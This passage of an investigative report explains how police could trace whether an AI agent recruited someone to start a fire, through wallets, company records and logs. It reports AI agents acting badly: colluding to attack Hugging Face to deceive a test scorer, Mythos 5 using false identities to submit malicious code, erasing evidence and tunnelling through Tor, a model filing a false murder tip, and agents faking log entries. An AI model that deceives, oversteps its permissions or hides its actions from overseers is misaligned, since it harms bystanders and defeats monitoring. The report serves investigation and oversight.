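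These systems are built for buying from shops, however, not for sending money to a private wallet, so an agent paying the depot recruit would more likely have used an ordinary crypto wallet. Coinbase and others offer wallets for agents, in which the owner sets spending limits and the company can log each transfer. A developer can also give an agent a plain secret key in a file, in which case no company has any record beyond the public ledger.

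### The wallet behind the depot payments

Suppose the analyst finds that one wallet funded the three addresses that paid the recruit, and that it also sent money to a company that rents out computers.

If the labels are right, whoever controlled that wallet paid for both the fire and the computer. Before relying on this, police have to rule out a broker. A wallet that paid 900 different addresses in a month probably belongs to someone who sells cryptocurrency, and the recruit's handler and the customer who rented the computer could be two strangers who used the same broker. The GRU payments that RUSI describes came from a wallet of that kind. A wallet that has only ever made eight payments, all to these addresses and the rental company, almost certainly had one user.

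Even then, the payment doesn't show what the computer did. Human recruiters might also rent one, for example to post advertisements from dozens of accounts or to hide where they are.

The price of a rented server is weak evidence of whether it runs an AI model. A basic server costs perhaps $10 a month and cannot run a large model. A machine with a powerful graphics processor at $3 an hour costs about $500 a week, which is a lot to spend on posting advertisements. But a $10 server is enough for an agent whose model runs at an AI company, so a cheap rental doesn't rule out an agent. If the rental is cheap, the analyst should look for payments to an AI company or to a service that resells access to models.

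Nobody has measured how often the wallets of AI agents or human handlers show the rental of an expensive machine, but invented figures can show how much such a rental might matter. Suppose police think there is a 10% chance that the handler was an AI agent. Suppose also that half of all agents' wallets would show a rental, compared with 5% of human handlers' wallets. A rental is then ten times as likely with an agent, so finding one raises the chance to about 53%. If 20% of human handlers' wallets show one, because many human handlers run their own translation or drafting models, the chance rises only to about 22%.

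The times of the payments can connect the rented machine to the chat. Suppose the prepaid credit ran out at 14:10 one day, the handler stopped answering a few minutes later, and the replies resumed soon after a payment from the wallet added more credit at 17:32. That would be strong evidence that the handler depended on the machine but, as with an AI company's outages, not that the handler was an AI agent.

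Police can then trace where the funding wallet's money came from. If it came from an exchange, they can ask for the customer's name and compare it with the one the rental company has on file. The ledger won't show whether that customer ordered the fire or gave an agent money for something else, but the timing of his deposits may help. If the recruit demanded 600 USDT at noon and the customer moved exactly 600 into the wallet at one o'clock, the customer was probably following the conversation, unless he had set up automatic top-ups. If he put in 5,000 two months earlier and never touched the wallet again, an agent or anyone else with the key could have spent the money without his knowledge.

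## Requesting records from AI, hosting and messaging companies

The wallet that funded the depot payments also paid a company that rents out computers, so police can ask that company for records. It should know who rented the computer and may still have the contents of its disk. Telegram should know where the handler's account logged in from. If the handler used a commercial model, the AI company that provides it may also have the instructions someone gave the model, which could show whether anyone asked for a fire.

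### From the chat to a company

The most dependable route starts with the permanent number of the handler's Telegram account. Since September 2024, Telegram's privacy policy has allowed the company to give the authorities a suspect's phone number and IP address in response to a valid court order. An IP address identifies a device or network on the internet, and public registers list which company holds each one. If a home broadband provider holds the address, police can ask it for the subscriber's name. If a hosting company holds it, someone probably ran the account from a rented machine, perhaps the one the wallet paid for.

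The hosting company can name the customer and copy the disk. Agent software often saves its conversations and settings as files, so the disk may contain the whole correspondence with the recruit. It may also contain an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to an AI company, which can use it to find the account.

This route can fail at the first step. The IP address may belong to a VPN, a service that relays many customers' traffic through shared addresses. The phone number may once have belonged to a stranger, as with the intermediary accounts that Vot Tak examined.

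Some leads point directly to an AI company. Payments from the wallet may have gone to one, an error notice in the chat may name a service, or the times when the handler went silent may match one company's outages. A match in writing style is a weaker lead because the tests sometimes attribute one company's model to another.

### Finding an account from a quoted message

OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police to send a binding legal order that names the responsible officer, the kinds of records they want and the period. They must also give enough information "to unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". An email address or an API key would do, but police who have only a Telegram chat have neither.

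US investigators faced a similar problem in 2025 and used quotations instead. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The government obtained a warrant that quoted this text and asked OpenAI for information on whoever had entered the prompts, including their other conversations and payment data. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine, and the warrant as the first known federal one to ask OpenAI for user data. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

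OpenAI can therefore probably find an account from quoted text, at least sometimes. Outsiders still don't know how far back the company can search, how much work it takes or whether free and paid accounts differ, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. OpenAI has searched its logs on a huge scale for traces of its own agents, but it would hardly go to that expense for one arson.

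Police have to choose the quotation carefully. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely in the Maine case because the warrant quoted specific text, including long replies. By contrast, a demand for everyone who searched for a certain street address could identify party guests and a pizza driver as well as an arsonist. In the depot chat, "Send the video when it's done" could match many accounts, while a 60-word reply about where else to stand when the depot gate is locked would probably match one.

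The recruit's messages may be better search terms than the handler's. A human handler who uses a model may rewrite its draft before sending it, and an exact search for the sent message would then miss the draft. But an agent has to pass the recruit's messages to its model to answer them, and a handler who can't read the recruit's language will paste them into a translator. Either way, the model usually receives the recruit's text with his spelling mistakes intact.

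Timestamps can confirm that an account matches the handler. If the account's log shows the recruit's sentence arriving at 14:03:07 and a reply leaving at 14:03:12, and the recruit's phone shows the same reply at 14:03:15, the account was almost certainly in use behind the handler's username.

Searching by quotation is legally contentious in the United States because warrants normally seek evidence about someone already suspected, while this kind uses evidence to find a suspect. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that courts are beginning to find broad versions, such as demands for everyone who typed a phrase into a search engine, unconstitutional. Pfefferkorn thinks the Maine warrant was properly limited because it sought one user, and the agent had already given ample grounds for suspecting that user. A request about the depot handler would also seek one user.

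### What the companies keep

The table shows what each kind of company ordinarily has. The periods vary between companies and change often.

| Company | What it has | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Account details, payments, logins, prompts, outputs and tool calls | Text from business customers often for about 30 days, saved chats until the user deletes them, payment records for years |
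| Hosting company | Customer details, payments, logins and the rented machine's disk | The disk often only until the rental ends, payment records for years |
| Telegram | Ordinary chats, phone number, IP addresses, devices and past usernames | Chats until someone deletes them, IP addresses and similar data for up to 12 months |

Telegram has the chats but says it doesn't hand them over, so police can expect a phone number and some IP addresses. An AI company is more likely to supply the text itself. As of 2025, OpenAI kept the text that passed through its API for up to 30 days by default, and some business customers had arranged for it to keep none.

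These periods are short compared with an investigation. If police arrest the depot recruit ten days after the handler's first message and spend five weeks tracing the wallet, an AI company with a 30-day limit will already have deleted the whole conversation. Police can prevent this with a preservation request, which obliges a US company to preserve an account's data while police obtain a warrant. OpenAI preserves data for 90 days and will extend this by another 90. Anthropic notes in its report on government requests that preservation doesn't by itself require it to disclose anything. But a company can preserve an account's data only if it can find the account, so police benefit from identifying it early even if the warrant will take months.

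### The legal routes

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets investigators obtain a customer's name, payment details and login addresses with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. They need a warrant for the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this rule covers prompts even though no second person receives them. She writes that for more than 20 years courts have readily treated what passes between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, although a computer is at the other end.

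OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant for text. The FBI has used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI's policy is vaguer about when it requires one. US agencies have other powers if they suspect a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's report mentions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers text as well as account details, and national security letters, which cover limited information about a user's identity.

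European police have to work out which OpenAI company to approach. OpenAI Ireland serves users who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and a US company serves most others. Police in the depot case don't know where the handler's operator lives, so they may have to approach both. Under the policy, foreign police normally have to go through government channels such as mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to use its own law to obtain the evidence. This can take months.

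Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has offered a quicker way to request records in every member state except Denmark. A judge or prosecutor in one country can send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. For any offence, a prosecutor can order data that identifies a customer. An order for the text of messages needs a judge's approval, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as arson usually does. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30.

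The regulation covers messaging services, hosting companies and other online services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves its users' conversations is probably covered. A company that only answers API requests and deletes the text after a month could argue that storage is not a defining feature of its service.

Police also have to consider whether the company will alert the handler's operator. OpenAI tells a user about a government request before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids the notice or the circumstances are exceptional. Investigators who want to keep the request secret therefore need a legal prohibition on notice, such as a US nondisclosure order.

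OpenAI's published figures show how quickly such requests have grown:

| Period | Account details only | Text of conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. OpenAI reports that in the second half of 2025 it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for text but only one of the ten emergency requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page, which has the 2026 figures, doesn't give the number of disclosures. OpenAI may disclose data without a legal order if someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but police have to explain why they can't wait. A message on the recruit's phone about another fire planned for that night could qualify, but a fire that has already happened would not.

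### Two arrests that began with a company's warning

Sometimes the AI company contacts the authorities first, as it did with the Budapest student. On 8 November 2026 the FBI passed the company's warning to Hungary's National Bureau of Investigation. Hungarian investigators, working with FBI agents stationed in the country, obtained the chat. According to 444.hu, the user planned to climb through an acquaintance's open window, kill her with a knife and attack her family.

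The investigators soon identified the intended victim. They found the user by combining data from the chatbot app with Hungary's register of foreign residents, according to *V Budapešti zadržali ženu, ktorá komunikovala s četbotom o vražde*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. On 12 November they arrested the user, a student, at her rented flat, searched it and copied the data from her phone and computer.

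Two months earlier, another American AI company's warning had reached Hungary by the same route. A 16-year-old in Győr had written to a chatbot about attacks on groups and individuals and about suitable weapons. Police arrested him at home on 15 September on suspicion of threatening a terrorist act, according to 444.hu's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026).

Both cases show how quickly police can act on an AI company's records. However, the four days in the Budapest case cover only the time from the FBI's warning to the arrest. Neither report gives the date of the student's messages or the time the company took to react. Both users wrote openly about violence, which made their chats easier to recognise, but the fire might be only one line in an agent's log, among thousands about other work.

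Even if the company never warned anyone, its systems may have flagged the account, as Google's allegedly did with Jonathan Gavalas's account. Police should ask for any flags, their dates and whether an employee looked at them, because the company may keep them after deleting the text of the chats.

### What the logs show about intent

No published log shows an agent recruiting someone for a crime. The closest available records come from hacking and show how much a log can reveal about who wanted what.

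In May 2026, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found a server that a Russian-speaking criminal had accidentally left open. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 of his session logs from Gemini CLI, a Google tool for giving a Gemini model orders from a terminal. The logs cover 19 March to 21 April. He controlled a small network of hijacked computers, eight of them at a dental clinic, and typed his orders in ordinary Russian, such as "Check which machines are online right now" (in translation).

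The logs record plans as well as actions. He discussed whether a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada was feasible. In one session he asked for a program that would spread by itself to as many computers as possible. The model refused and he moved on to other tasks, so his victims' computers would hold no trace of the request. He had also told the model, in a standing instruction, that he was an "authorized pen tester", someone companies pay to test their security. A prosecutor could use that false claim as evidence that he knew the work was illegal.

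In the logs Trend Micro studied, the user wrote 11% of the text and the model wrote the rest. Trend Micro counted 59 unprompted suggestions from the model, including one for how to use an idle hijacked computer. The fire in the depot case could have begun as such a suggestion. The log would show whether the operator or the model mentioned it first, and whether the operator then approved it, ignored it or never saw it.

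ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises a similar case that the security company SOCRadar published on 20 November. A French-speaking operator typed 1,801 orders to an agent over nine days in November, and the agent made 5,779 requests to its model. He had removed most of the model's tendency to refuse, and it refused only 41 times. He wanted data to sell and bank details for fraud, mostly from targets in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar could reconstruct this because he, too, had left his server open.

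The number of orders in a log helps show how closely a person directed the agent. Someone who typed 200 a day was directing the work closely. If the depot handler's log contained only two human messages in a month, the agent was working largely alone. Police would still have to read both messages, because one order to burn the depot is enough to make the handler a delegated agent. If the messages asked for something else and the idea of a fire first appears in the model's output, police have evidence of an unsanctioned agent.

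### The Hugging Face logs

The fullest public record of unsanctioned agents comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test and told each to use one specific weakness, but many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later let three outside researchers read the logs, and they published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

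Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. To Hugging Face, this looked like an intruder taking credentials and private data. But according to the logs, the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

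About 1,300 of the logs included the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model generates while working out its next step. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, Axios reports. A chain of thought can omit things that influenced the model, but this one matches the instructions, messages and actions, none of which suggests that a person ordered the attack.

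If an agent hired the depot recruit, its chain of thought might include the reason for the fire. But the agent that wrote to him may have been passing on another agent's assignment, and its log might not contain the original reason. At Hugging Face, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of them. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that one agent. If police find an order from another agent, they also have to get that agent's log, which another company may hold. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying each AI action to the people behind it "thin" identification and compares it with banks' identity checks. The paper proposes that the law require identifiable human owners for the entities through which AIs act. No such rule exists, so for now police have to trace each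 assignment by hand.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators' record had gaps. Most of the logs lacked small pieces, and none recorded when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. At least 96 logs, about 7%, contained commands or results that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out more convincing ones. They spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing, and relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes.

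A recruitment log would be far shorter, and police could check it against records the agent cannot alter. Every message the log shows going to the recruit should appear on his phone with the same wording and nearly the same timestamp, and every payment should appear on the public ledger.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found their connection through a comparison of this kind. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Neither company could identify the culprit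 from its own evidence alone.

### When the records lead to the wrong person

The account holder named in a company's records may be a victim. The operator whom SOCRadar followed worked from a server he had hijacked from a small business in France, so police who asked the hosting company for the customer's name would have got the name of the business. OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and some logins at Hugging Face therefore appeared under the names of uninvolved users.

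The victim's account can still help police. Its login records may show an IP address that the owner never used, and its bills may show when someone else began using it. The SOCRadar case ended when someone revoked the agent's API key on 14 November. If the depot handler stopped sending messages at the moment an AI company revoked a stolen key, police would know which account it had used, even though the account's owner had nothing to do with the fire.

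If the handler was an open-weight model on a rented machine, the machine's disk is the only likely source of a log. It may hold the model, its instructions and every message. In the depot case the prepaid credit ran out once. If it runs out again and nobody tops it up, the hosting company will eventually wipe the disk for the next customer. The preservation request to the hosting company is therefore more urgent than any request to Telegram, which may keep IP address records for months.

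### Companies that notice late

A company can also have the records and not know what they contain. These are the dates in three cases from 2026:

| Incident | What the agent did | When the company made the connection | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
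| False murder tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October |

The Medicare agent was researching public spending on healthcare. When it met obstacles, it broke into the statistics portal and got into three other government systems, according to Live Science. The portal held totals rather than patients' records, but the Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the break-in.

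OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The staff who looked into these signs had the logs but didn't recognise how serious the activity was.

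In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description and left the contact boxes blank. PhillyVoice reports that Anthropic says its records indicate the model wrote the tip as sample content, not to mislead the police. A detective who had only the tip would reasonably have suspected a lying witness.

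Nobody discovered that false tip for 72 days, more than twice as long as many companies keep their customers' text. If an ordinary customer's agent had sent it under a 30-day limit, the log would have been deleted before anyone looked. Some of the other incidents in Anthropic's report did happen during ordinary use of the model.

The tip also came from an internal test with no customer involved, so if police had asked Anthropic in August for the customer account behind it, a search would have found nothing. In the depot case, police should ask AI companies to search their own tests and training runs as well as their customers' traffic, and to state which systems and dates the search covered. If a company searched only the last 30 days of customer logs, "no records found" is very weak evidence that its model didn't write to the recruit.

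## Whether an AI handler leaves fewer traces than a state intelligence service

If the AI companies search their records and find nothing, the depot investigators still have the usual suspect in European sabotage cases, a state intelligence service such as Russia's GRU. An AI handler would leave different evidence than an intelligence service. For example, an AI agent has no colleagues who can defect, but it needs a computer to run its model, while an intelligence officer can work from a phone.

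The fair comparison is with an officer who works online. Someone who recruits strangers over Telegram from an office in Moscow has already given up most of the meetings and border crossings that used to expose spies, so replacing him with software removes fewer traces than it would have removed forty years ago. The recruit's phone would look much the same in both cases. The differences are mostly in what police might find elsewhere:

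| Trace | State service working online | AI agent | Which probably leaves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The handler, his superiors and colleagues, any of whom can defect or be recognised | Whoever set up or pays for the agent, who may know nothing about the crime | State service |
| Travel and meetings | Few, but some officers still meet recruits | None, except by people the agent hires | State service |
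| Language errors | Mistakes that suggest a mother tongue, unless software translates | Few mistakes, but typical habits of wording | About the same |
| Money | Brokers, intermediaries and sometimes cash | A card, wallet or account that someone else usually filled | About the same |
| Accounts | Messaging accounts, some of them bought or borrowed | The same, often with accounts at AI or hosting companies as well | AI agent |
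| Computing | A phone or laptop | A model that has to run for as long as the operation lasts | AI agent |
| Written records | The chat, and files inside the service | The chat, instructions, tool calls and often the model's reasoning | AI agent |
| Repetition across cases | Shared price lists, brokers and methods | Similar choices by copies of one model | AI agent, if police can compare cases |

### People, travel and motive

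Anyone who knows about a state operation can talk. As an invented example, suppose ten people know, and each has a 2% chance per year of defecting or accidentally giving the operation away. The chance that at least one of them does so within five years is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50), compared with about 10% if only one person knows. Real colleagues would not act independently, but a large staff is still a risk. If an unsanctioned AI agent ran the recruit, nobody on the handler's side could confess.

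Investigators can also identify individual officers. Lithuanian authorities have named three suspects in the GRU's parcel operations, and journalists identified a young Russian diplomat as the person behind the account that ordered the London fires. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four GRU officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into wireless networks, and one of them had kept the receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. An AI agent would not leave travel receipts.

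An intelligence officer may have habits from his training and earlier postings, such as a favourite cover story or a way of checking whether a recruit is lying, and investigators who have studied one of his operations may recognise him in the next. A model also has habits, but every copy shares them, so they help police identify the model, which thousands of people may be using.

Travel exposes officers more than it used to. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former CIA officer in the CIA's journal, describes cameras outside the homes of suspected officers and at transport hubs. Software can search the recordings for moments when an officer brushed past a stranger, then identify the stranger by his face. According to *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report by the US think tank SCSP, security services keep such data indefinitely, so an old trip can expose an officer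 years later.

Like an officer who stays in Moscow, an AI agent never travels. But if it needs someone to collect a parcel or install a camera, it has to hire another person, who has a phone and may walk past the same cameras. The people who leave the physical traces then know as little as the depot recruit does.

Police can also narrow the list of suspects by considering which governments would want an attack. Few would pay for fires at both Ukrainian army vehicles and a Ukrainian community office in Riga, so a recruiter's price list gives police reason to suspect Russia before anyone has traced an account. An unsanctioned agent might want a fire because of some detail of an unrelated task, which police would have little chance of guessing. In the depot case they would probably suspect Russia anyway, because a fire at a transport site fits the known pattern, and they could spend months investigating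 the wrong suspect.

Having no motive helps only an unsanctioned agent. If a person told the agent to arrange the fire, that person had a motive, and police can look for them much as they would look for a human handler.

### Language and money

An officer who writes Lithuanian as a second language may put words in Russian order or translate a Russian idiom literally, and an analyst can then guess his mother tongue. A model makes fewer such mistakes. However, the officer can use the same model to translate, so police can no longer infer much from perfect Lithuanian about who is writing.

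Payments from an AI handler probably leave about the same trail as payments from a state intelligence service. In the chat and on the ledger, either would look like a stranger's wallet paying a recruit.

### Accounts, computers and records

A state can give its officer a genuine passport in a false name and a phone that nobody can connect to him. An AI agent usually has to get its accounts and tools from companies, which can log what it does and close its accounts. Running the model for a month of conversation with one recruit may cost only a few dollars, but police can also question the company that bills for it.

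The largest difference is how much is written down. When the recruiter Sasha went to consult his boss, the reporter saw only the new assignment he came back with. If two AI agents had had the same exchange, both the question and the answer would have existed as text. State services keep files too, but police rarely see them unless someone carries them out, as the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin did in 1992, bringing thousands of pages of notes to Britain.

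Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. After Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test in July 2026, the company repeatedly restarted it from one point in the test record. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of the restarts, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

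Suppose four recruits in four cities had put their handler in exactly the same situation. A model that makes a certain choice 83% of the time would make it in all four cases about 47% of the time, and a model that makes it 13% of the time would do so about 0.03% of the time. Real situations are never identical, so matches would be looser. Different models can also share a habit. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), four Mythos 5 runs and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used the same type of public service to put their own attack tools online.

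Police who recover an agent's log could try the same experiment. They would restart the model from the message just before anyone mentioned a fire and count how often it suggested one. If it did so in 40 of 100 attempts, the idea could easily have come from the model. If it never did, police should check whether the log is missing an instruction. They would need the same version of the model and the same tools, and the company may have withdrawn that version.

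### The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026

The incident that led to those restarts is the best public check on both sides of the comparison. During a cybersecurity exercise at AISI, agents used false identities to deceive strangers, though they hired no one. The institute could compare what the strangers saw with what its own machines had recorded.

Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agents had more freedom than an ordinary customer's would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

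Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AI Security Institute cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. AISI warns against reading the 19 as separate incidents, because most belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly.

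In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the name of a public software project happened to match a word from the exercise, and another developer's email domain matched an entry on the test machine. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI, so a detective looking for someone with a motive to harm them would have found nobody.

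The agent wrote a change to the project that contained malicious code and submitted it to the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It invented one person to submit the code and another to vouch for it, and it sent the maintainers files and messages under false names. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that it signed one message in Danish because a maintainer spoke Danish, the kind of detail a foreign officer might get wrong.

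A bystander then warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence. AISI adds that the agent considered starting again under a new identity. The effort lasted 34 hours, and the maintainer refused the code.

The concealment achieved very little against people who were paying attention. The agent rewrote the record after the bystander's warning, too late to stop anyone from knowing, and the second identity did not persuade the maintainer. But the false names did hide who was behind the accounts. The maintainer and the bystander could recognise dangerous code, but they had no way to tell that an AI agent in a government test had written it.

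The agent then gave itself away by using Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed Tor traffic leaving a test machine. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this was odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

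The activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents during the test, so the alert came from general security monitoring. If the agent had used only its ordinary connection, AISI might have found out much later, perhaps from a complaint by the maintainer.

The agents also left traces that an intelligence officer would avoid. One posted public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed these instructions. In a separate run, according to iTnews, an agent published its own login details so that other agents could find them. The one GPT-5.6 Sol agent that misbehaved opened accounts with six companies, and police could have asked each company for records.

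Outside investigators would have had false names and network addresses that led to Tor, which is no better than the depot chat. AISI, however, had the full transcripts and could list every action afterward. The test supports the view that an AI handler leaves fewer traces than a state service for the victim to find, but more for whoever runs the agent.

Even a complete transcript can mislead readers about what an agent believed. iTnews quotes the agent's reasoning that "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," but the agent still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI said in August that it could not be certain how far the agent believed this.

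AISI's later experiments suggest that police should not take such reasoning at face value. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real person outside the exercise did not reduce the attacks.

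An agent that hired the depot recruit might therefore have written in its log that he was probably a character in a test. Police should treat that sentence as they would a suspect's excuse. The order to start the fire and the payment for it are better evidence of what the agent was doing.

### Where the model runs

AISI could reconstruct everything because the agents ran on its own machines. Police in the depot case would start from the maintainer's position, and whether they could learn more would depend on who controls the computer running the AI.

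If the model runs on a company's service, an AI handler probably leaves more usable evidence than a state intelligence service, because the company has to obey court orders and the GRU does not. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged behaviour like Mythos 5's immediately. That is the company's own claim, and a chat about photographs of a bus depot would look less alarming than an attack on software. The text of the chats may also be deleted within weeks, whereas a defector can describe an operation decades later.

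The strongest case for an AI handler leaving fewer traces than a state service is an open-weight model on a rented machine. During the rental, the disk may hold more evidence than an officer's phone would. Once the hosting company has wiped it, police may have only customer and payment records. If those lead to a stolen identity, police would have less to work with than in a state operation, where the officers and their colleagues may still talk.

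The third possibility is an agent running on the developer's own systems during a test or training run. Investigators would have no customer account to trace, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The victim might also notice before the developer did, as Hugging Face did in July.

Searching transcripts afterwards can also miss incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

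That result is good evidence that few similar break-ins remain undiscovered in those transcripts. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because a reviewer looking for unauthorised access to computers could overlook a polite conversation with a man who wanted casual work.

### Intelligence services that use AI

A state service can also use AI agents itself, and two publications describe how it might do so. SCSP held workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. Its report proposes that software find possible sources, study their grievances and start conversations with them, while officers take over the delicate parts. The software could manage hundreds of conversations at once and retain all of them word for word.

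SCSP illustrates this with a story written by a language model and set in 2028. A system called MARA notices a researcher in a foreign ministry who has been complaining anonymously about his work. With an officer's permission, it writes to him on a technical message board under an invented identity. After about a week he suggests a secure way to stay in touch. MARA gives the officer the whole conversation, and she takes over and arranges to meet him, posing as a corporate recruiter. MARA later drafts the report of the meeting.

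Mulligan writes mostly about what services ought to do, not what they do now. He suggests that software could hold the first conversation with people who offer secrets, since many of them are fantasists or hostile plants and each meeting exposes an officer. It could also advise officers on how to persuade a particular source. But a security service can use the same software to predict an officer's route through a city, so he wants officers to keep some human unpredictability in their plans.

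He also expects convincing fake voices and messages to make people trust electronic contact less. Intelligence services would then rely more on older methods, such as leaving a hidden package for someone else to collect. If he is right, AI could bring back some of the physical traces that remote recruitment has removed.

Both publications are mainly about people with access to secrets, who may need to trust their handler for years. SCSP warns that such a person might feel betrayed on learning that he had risked his life for a machine. A man hired to burn a depot only needs to believe that he will be paid. So sabotage by disposable recruits is the work a service could most easily hand over entirely to software, though neither publication proposes this.

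Mulligan mentions in a footnote that a security service's AI could also check something on the ground by advertising a small job, such as taking a photograph, to people nearby. The depot recruit's first task would fit that description. A stranger who pays for a photograph may be working for a hostile state, a private customer or the country's own security service.

A service that adopts these tools still has officers, whose colleagues, habits and travel can leave traces, and it adds accounts, computers and transcripts that can leave more. SCSP wants an accountable person to make the final decision to recruit someone and to approve each important task. If a service followed that advice, its logs would probably show which officer had approved what, which police almost never learn from a recruit's chat.

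Police would rarely see the logs of an AI handler's conversations, because an intelligence service can run the model on its own computers, beyond the reach of foreign courts. But a leak would reveal more than it used to. Mulligan recalls Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold the names of trainees to Moscow. Someone with access to a system like MARA could copy hundreds of complete conversations, including the orders given to recruits already arrested.

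## Judging whether an AI was behind the tasking

Most investigators will never see a leak like that, so police have to judge the depot handler from several inconclusive findings. They can combine them by writing down how probable each of the four explanations seemed at the start, and how probable each finding would be if that explanation were true. The result will be no more accurate than the guesses in it, but a colleague or a defence lawyer can see which guess the conclusion depends on.

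### Combining three findings

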